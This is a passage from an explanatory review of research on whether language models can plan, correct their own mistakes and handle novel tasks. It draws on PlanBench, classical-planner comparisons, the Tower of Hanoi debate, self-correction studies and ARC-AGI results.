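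o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. In a follow-up, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, paired o1 models with an external verifier, as in LLM-Modulo, which raised their success rate.

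### Against the best classical planners

PlanBench's problems are small, and later models may have seen them in training. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated in 2026 to include newer models) used a harder test of 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

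Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, the validator Kambhampati's group had used, checked every plan, and any valid plan counted regardless of its length.

For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran the classical planners LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in this research, and the other planners won two tracks of the 2023 competition.

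| System | Solved, plain names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These results show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with the best classical planners. They don't show that it was better, because it solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu and each model had a single attempt. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

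The biggest jump was from GPT-4.1, which solved 20 tasks, to GPT-5, which solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. If so, the result does not refute the claim about scale, because OpenAI did more than make the model larger. It does show that a system can write correct plans token by token. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for a lift carrying passengers between floors, had 1,729 steps.

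In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked all the blocks before it started building, a well-known method that it may have learned from text. It still had to apply the method to hundreds of blocks in a new arrangement without making an illegal move. This takes more than recalling a plan, but less search than finding an efficient one.

### Recall and scrambled names

Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the tasks with random names to check whether it was relying on knowledge of particular domains. It often identified the puzzle. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a box-pushing game on a grid, from the structure of the rules. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain it solved.

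| Domain | Task | Recognised under random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Best classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to set places | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
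| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | No | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | No | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | No | 45 | 44 | 38 |

Scrambling the names lowered the model's total by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. If the model had depended on remembering the domain, the drop should have been larger in the second group, so it must have worked largely from the rules in the prompt. Chance alone can probably move an individual domain's score by several tasks, though, since the model solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with plain ones.

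The check has two weaknesses. Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so Gemini may have recognised a domain without the summary showing it. Also, 84 of the 134 successes in the unrecognised domains came from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, a pattern that a model following the rules can find without much search.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the drop under random names differently, arguing that it confirms that recent progress comes from knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. This fits DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its successes, and to some extent GPT-5, which lost 26%, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 6%. However, Gemini reasoned for longer when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so meaningful names shortened its reasoning even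 on problems it could solve without them.

A model with less room to reason may depend much more on names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested a model on small Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40% with all replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. The researchers capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of what a reasoning model can do with thirty times as many.

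### Finding the shortest plan

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a model could also find the shortest plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which the blocks needed for a new tower started out in separate towers. Each could therefore be dug out independently. Moving a block out of the way takes two actions, and so does adding a block to the new tower, which gives:

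shortest plan = 2 × (blocks to clear away) + 2 × (blocks in the new tower − 1)

In the easiest problem of the main series, block 3 had to go on block 16. Seven blocks covered block 3 and three covered block 16, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

The 33 problems in this series became progressively larger, with more and taller towers and more blocks in the new tower. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for 16 of them, and the longest of these plans had 536 actions. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, so that unstacking a block, for example, became detaching a node from its parent. Gemini found the shortest plan for 14 of these, including one with 1,284 actions.

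LAMA solved only seven of the 33 problems, but it had 60 seconds for each, whereas Corrêa and colleagues gave it 30 minutes. These results therefore do not show that Gemini plans better than LAMA.

Gemini was also much less consistent in the other series. When the number of towers grew and each supplied a block, it produced valid plans for 14 of 43 problems, nine of them the shortest possible. (The paper's text puts this success rate at about 58%, which does not match its detailed results.) When each tower held two of the needed blocks, so Gemini could no longer treat the towers separately, it produced valid plans for 18 of 50 problems. Only five were the shortest possible, and most of the others were about 25% to 35% too long. Gemini seems to have a good method for problems that split into independent parts, but no general way of finding shortest plans.

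Gemini's successful answers used about 47 reasoning tokens for every action in the shortest plan. This steady ratio suggests that the model traced the stacks and worked through the moves one by one. Larger problems took more tokens, as the theorems on chain of thought would suggest.

### Small puzzles that strong models failed

Other studies found that reasoning models failed at puzzles with simple rules. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable starting positions, and none needs more than 31 moves.

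Four models attempted 50 random puzzle positions without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% on the first attempt when the prompt included examples of a search procedure. With only the rules, it solved 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one puzzle under any of the three prompts. Most failures were illegal moves, which suggests that the models did not track the board accurately.

The models then got up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, continuing from the last legal position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when the researchers told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. Solved puzzles took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens each.

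In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves at each step and the model chose one. No model solved any puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the models planned badly even when they did not have to work out which moves were legal.

But this experiment also made planning harder by showing the model only the current board and its previous move in each request, not the plan it had been following or the earlier positions. A model might find a valid route, make the first move, then find a different route on the next request and go back the way it came. Schepanowski and Ling replied that it could have chosen another move, but to avoid a longer loop it would have needed to know where it had already been. Their result on whole solutions is stronger evidence of a weakness, though it comes from only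 50 examples of one puzzle.

The best-known negative study came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
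- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of checkers by sliding them or jumping over the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi did not help.

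*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised several objections. The most damaging was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross safely in a boat that holds three, but the models had been given a score of zero on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a later revision, but pointed out that their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

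Lawsen also argued that models stopped because the list of moves was too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 or 13 discs. But by Lawsen's account, most models failed before nine discs. Lawsen suggested that they chose to stop early, and quoted one model's output about avoiding a long answer. Stopping early does not explain the errors Shojaee and colleagues found. With eight discs, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

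A third objection, based on the same arithmetic as LeCun's formula, was that even a constant risk of error per move can look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. With a 1% risk per move and no corrections, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five discs, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. Shojaee and colleagues answered that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they turned off random sampling. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token.

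Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always got it right. He admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They are right that writing one is weak evidence of planning. But if the models already know the method, and fail even when the prompt supplies it, writing out the long list of moves mainly tests how accurately they can carry it out. The Hanoi results are better evidence for LeCun's point about accumulating errors than for the claim that models cannot find a plan.

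In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing from the last position reached, so that output length could not explain a failure. The model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

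In River Crossing, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles are much smaller but have few safe sequences of crossings, whereas a larger boat lets the model repeat a simple pattern.

GPT-5 could write a 1,729-step plan for a lift and still fail at most 8-puzzles, perhaps because a lift can deliver passengers one at a time without undoing earlier trips. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often pushes another out. The results of Corrêa and colleagues also fit this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks but only 15 in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner cannot be pulled out again. A plan's length seems to matter less than the amount of search needed to find it, although Sokoban was also hard for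 classical planners.

The 1,729-step plan also shows that newer models can carry out very long procedures, at least sometimes. If each step had carried a 1% risk of error, the chance of getting every step right would have been about 3 in 100 million.

### Cost, guarantees and impossible goals

Language models still need far more computing resources than classical planners to solve a problem already written in PDDL. Corrêa and colleagues ran each classical planner on a single processor core, and it typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and the researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

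Classical planners also offer guarantees. A correctly built one returns only valid plans, and one that searches exhaustively will find a plan if there is one, given enough time and memory. In practice a planner can run out of either, which is why Scorpion Maidu missed 126 of the 360 tasks. When a classical planner fails, it returns nothing, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks complete. A validator can catch that plan if there is a formal description to check it against, but this does not show whether the model missed a solution or the goal was impossible.

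Language models still struggled to recognise impossible goals in a test published in October 2026. For *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of them impossible, and checked the models' answers against hidden PDDL descriptions. Across all runs, the models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and by then old, so the best current models may well do better.

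The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When models acted through tools, one step at a time, the best solved only 40%, because a single illegal action ended the attempt. Acting should in principle have been no harder, since a model could read the whole task, write a plan and then carry it out, but the models mostly acted without checking the current state.

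Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plans. Bohnet and colleagues' results are an exception only for problems that split into separate parts.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that language models should write planners instead of plans. A model would produce a search program for a family of problems, and engineers would verify it once and run it on each new case with little compute. The model would be needed only to build the program, so engineers could catch its mistakes before anyone relied on a plan.

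## Can language models find and correct their own mistakes?

LeCun's formula treats every error as permanent, and Kambhampati argued that a model that retrieves its answers cannot reliably check them. Experiments in 2023 largely supported both claims. When models reviewed their own answers without help, the answers rarely improved and often got worse. Reasoning models recover from errors much more often. But a 2025 system that completed a million steps without a mistake relied on software to discard the model's errors, rather than on the model to correct them.

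### Noticing an error and repairing it

To correct a mistake, a model has to notice it and then repair it. Researchers test the first step by asking a model whether a given answer is right, and the second by telling the model that an answer is wrong and asking for another. In the hardest test, the model reviews its own answer with no hint about whether it was right.

A review without hints can also do harm, because the model may change a correct answer. Suppose a share a of the original answers are right. The review spoils a share b of those and fixes a share w of the wrong ones. Then:

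accuracy after review = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × w

Reviewing its own answers makes a model more accurate only if w/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that were right before the review, w is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and b is the share of right answers it spoils. If the model was right half the time, w only has to be greater than b, but if it was right 95.5% of the time, w has to be more than 21 times b.

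### What models could do in 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the model reviewed only wrong answers. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

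| Model and test | Original answer | After two unaided reviews | When reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The last column suggests that the models could fix many errors once they knew which answers were wrong, but guessing explains some of this. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked at random from the remaining ones would fix half its errors in two tries. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% and GPT-4 only 19%. Guessing helps much less on the mathematics problems, where GPT-3.5 fixed 35% of its errors.

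The harm from unaided review also depended on the wording. On the mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. When they asked the newer GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, it had only one fewer right answer out of 200 after two rounds on each of two tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence that review did not help than that it did harm.

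In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested more directly whether a model can notice its own mistakes. They had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and criticise them, with up to 15 rounds of revision. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 when it criticised its own plans, and 88 when the validator VAL checked them instead. Self-criticism seems to have helped a little, although Valmeekam and colleagues note that the extra attempts alone could explain the gain.

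These runs ended with 55 valid plans and 45 invalid ones. GPT-4 had approved 54 of the valid plans and 38 of the invalid ones. The second figure makes its judgement look worse than it was, because each run stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, and the final plans therefore include all its approvals but few of its rejections. The runs averaged about 3.5 plans each, so GPT-4 also rejected some 250 earlier plans, but the study did not score those decisions.

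On another task, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution it checked. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked it to colour the points of 100 small graphs so that no two connected points had the same colour. Checking a colouring only requires comparing the two colours at the ends of each connection. GPT-4 solved 16 graphs in one attempt, but only one when it criticised and revised its own work. During the revisions it produced correct colourings for 40 of the graphs but recognised none of these colourings as correct, usually because it reported clashes between points that were not connected. In a separate test, it accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

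With a reliable checker, GPT-4 solved about 40 graphs. Giving it a full list of clashes helped no more than just telling it to try again. When Stechly and colleagues drew 15 independent answers for each graph and let the checker pick out any correct one, GPT-4 also solved 40. On this task, GPT-4 was in effect guessing and the checker was picking out the correct guesses, much as Kambhampati's theory predicted.

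These experiments do not support LeCun's premise in its strict form, since GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its wrong mathematics answers when it reviewed only those. But a model working alone was not told which answers were wrong, and the correct answers it mistakenly changed could offset the wrong ones it fixed.

### How training can reward second thoughts

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own mistakes. Before this training, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reviewed its answers.

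Simple training methods did not work well. When the researchers trained the model on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. It also got better at fixing the mistakes in the examples but worse at fixing new ones it made. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer immediately and then repeating it.

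Their method, SCoRe, makes this shortcut less attractive in two stages:

1. Training rewards only the revised answer and penalises the model if its original answers drift from what it used to write. The model therefore keeps making its old mistakes and has to earn its reward by fixing them.
2. Training then rewards both answers, with a bonus for improvement. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns extra, and spoiling a right one costs extra.

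| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition mathematics | Original answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong answers fixed (share of all problems) | Right answers spoiled (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training on example corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's mathematics score by 11.2 points. After training, it raised the score by 4.4. Nearly all of this change came from spoiling fewer right answers, so in mathematics SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. In programming, it also taught the model to correct wrong answers. A Gemini 1.0 Pro model did this on 15.2% of problems after training, compared with 7.9% before. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, but their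 result shows that developers can raise a model's chance of fixing its mistakes.

Reasoning models learn to correct themselves within a single chain of thought, and with a simpler reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each training question. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring the reward for format. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

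The score depends only on the final answer, so an attempt in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer scores the same as one with no mistakes. If attempts that include rechecking succeed more often, training makes rechecking more common, and nobody has to mark where a mistake occurred.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" grew five- to sevenfold. In one much-quoted solution, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem again. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. However, at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and answers became much longer, which may explain some of the increase.

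### Whether the habit was already there

Other researchers doubted that reinforcement learning had created this behaviour. They looked for it in base models, which have had only the initial training on text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "aha" and "wait" and set out to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when they included such reflections. This comparison is hard to interpret because a model may reflect more on harder questions. By contrast, *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a model that reasons without writing text was more accurate on questions where it backtracked.

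*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly trained models reasoning that contained planted errors. The models corrected some of these errors, and they explicitly pointed out more of them as pre-training went on. This counts against Kambhampati's view that ordinary text contains almost nothing that could teach a model to correct errors.

A model's behavior before reinforcement learning also seems to affect how much it gains from the training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B already checked its work and backtracked, and it improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which did not. After the researchers trained Llama on text that contained these habits, it gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen.

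Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a pattern of internal activity in a base Llama model that triggered backtracking when they added it to the reasoning version, but not when they added it to the base model. Later training had apparently taught the model to backtrack using something the base model already represented.

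The dispute continued into October 2026. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where the word "wait" enters a model's training, treats one reported case of the word emerging during reinforcement learning as an exception. It adds that a report of self-checking emerging in a trillion-parameter model did not measure how often the base model had used words like "wait". Most likely, base models backtrack occasionally and reinforcement learning makes them do it much more. If so, models began to learn self-correction by predicting text, but the critics were right that this did not make them do it reliably.

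### The same error in someone else's words

A model may also fail to correct an error that it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" for the question 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A typical model pointed out the mistake in the user's message, but when the mistake was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

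Tsui measures this "blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Language models without reasoning training often fail to correct errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot, measured as the relative drop in the recovery rate, averaged 64.5% across 14 such models. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own replies. The problems ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

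Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. So these models could correct the error but rarely started to on their own. Their training data helps explain why. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training one Llama model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%, though almost none of the examples were about mathematics.

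The benchmark contains only faulty answers, so it does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one, which the results of Huang and colleagues suggest could matter. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own. When Tsui presented real errors that models had left uncorrected as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For most of the rest, it is unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge or just failed to use it. Still, a single word and some extra training examples can restore much of a model's ability to recover, which makes it hard to argue that errors are permanent because of how the model generates text.

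### Errors that lead to more errors

On long tasks, a model has to continue after a mistake, whether or not it notices. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

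Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. They measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, regardless of whether the total it started from was right. Models did worse the more errors the record contained, including the largest models, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors.

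Razied, LeCun's defender, had predicted this effect. It weakens the reply that models will recover from errors on their own, at least for models without reasoning training. It doesn't change LeCun's formula, which already counts a text as lost after its first error.

Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, their chains of thought did not refer to those answers, so the models were working without the errors rather than correcting them. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models for the same reason, while prompting them to check their work solved only part of the problem.

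The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Only the final total counted, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 made errors and then fixed them.

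### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors out of the text altogether. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models in Apple's study had begun to fail at around eight discs. Meyerson's system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made each move as follows:

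1. A fresh copy of the model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It sees nothing else of the history.
2. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. Software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In tests, about a tenth of very long replies were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 short ones.
4. The software collects more replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer on to the next copy.

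If each reply is right with probability p, and the wrong replies all agree with one another (the worst case), the probability that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is:

P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion times, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same model would make around 1,000 errors. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task ten times as long needs few extra votes per move.

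The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two separate runs never made an error on the same position, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model consistently chose the same wrong move in some position, that move would win the vote.

The run is weak evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task. It also contains no self-correction in the usual sense, since no copy of the model identified a mistake and fixed it. It matters to LeCun's argument because his premise can be true of each reply while his conclusion is false for the system. Dividing the task was essential. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers to their addition task helped only marginally.

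### Checks inside and outside the model

In the planning results from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its tasks with no validator to report its errors, so any checking took place in its own chain of thought. As with GPT-5's sums, the score does not show how many mistakes the model made and corrected.

A model that acts step by step has to check before each action. In the October 2026 test of planning agents, the models mostly did not check, though some of them were small and old.

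An external verifier can detect mistakes for the model. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that when a programmer's tests fully specify what a program should do, running them shows whether the code is right, and the error messages help the model fix it. Miranda notes that the proof checker Lean does the same for mathematics, which lets a model go back and try a different step.

These verifiers have limits. A test suite misses faults in behaviour that nobody thought to test, and Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. No such program exists for a market forecast or a literature review, so without a human reviewer, the only check is the judgement of the model itself or of another model.

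## Can they handle tasks unlike their training data?

Chollet predicted that a language model would fail at any task for which its training had given it no suitable program, and he built ARC-AGI to supply such tasks. In mid-2024, the best directly prompted model solved 14% of the hidden puzzles. By November 2026, the best reasoning model solved more than 95% of the hidden puzzles in two versions of the test and had a perfect score on a third, which consists of games without instructions. AI also helped solve famous open problems in mathematics that year. Reasoning models can therefore handle at least some new tasks. But many cheaper models still fail at the games, and outsiders don't know how much the leading developers trained their models for them.

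### Thousands of guesses from an unchanged model

The first large gain came when Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write programs to solve the puzzles. As Greenblatt (2024) explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, the model wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. He then showed it the errors in the 12 most promising ones, and it wrote about 3,000 revised versions. He submitted the three most common answers from the programs that reproduced every example.

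This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. The revisions raised the score from 37% to 50%, which would otherwise have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in each puzzle, although its weights stayed fixed. Otherwise, 8,000 guesses would have been far too few. If the right program were a sequence of five operations from a set of 100, 8,000 random sequences would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

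Some readers objected that a person had studied the puzzles, devised the strategy and spent six days refining it, and that the method would not work on other kinds of task without more human effort. This is a fair objection to calling the whole system general, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4o's guesses came so close to the right rules.

### o3 and the original puzzles

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better without a person designing a search for it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave a preview version 100 hidden puzzles at two levels of computation:

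| Attempts per puzzle | Solved | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

A person could be hired to solve a puzzle for about $5. In both settings, o3 used an average of about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the 12-point increase in score came from making about 170 times as many attempts, not from reasoning longer in each one.

OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant to teach the format, and the hidden ones have different rules, but ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it solved 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The released o3 was a different model with less computation available, so its lower scores do not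 show how much the training had helped the earlier version. Its score at low effort was still eight times GPT-4o's score when prompted directly.

These results are evidence against the claim that autoregressive language models cannot, even in principle, handle tasks unlike their training data. They are consistent with the critics' claim that scale alone is not enough, because OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest language models still did poorly on the original puzzles if they could not reason before answering.

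### Harder grids, and the effect of practice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required solvers to combine several rules or work out what a symbol stood for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The released version of o3 solved less than 3% of them.

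The best entry in the 2025 contest, a small model trained on generated puzzles and again during the test, solved 24%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Contest entries, which have to run offline, improved almost as much. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

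These scores are hard to interpret because developers can produce unlimited practice material. A model can invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and have a program check the solutions, and the developer can then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few hidden test puzzles would be very different from every practice puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta when given grids of plain numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much the data helped it with new puzzles.

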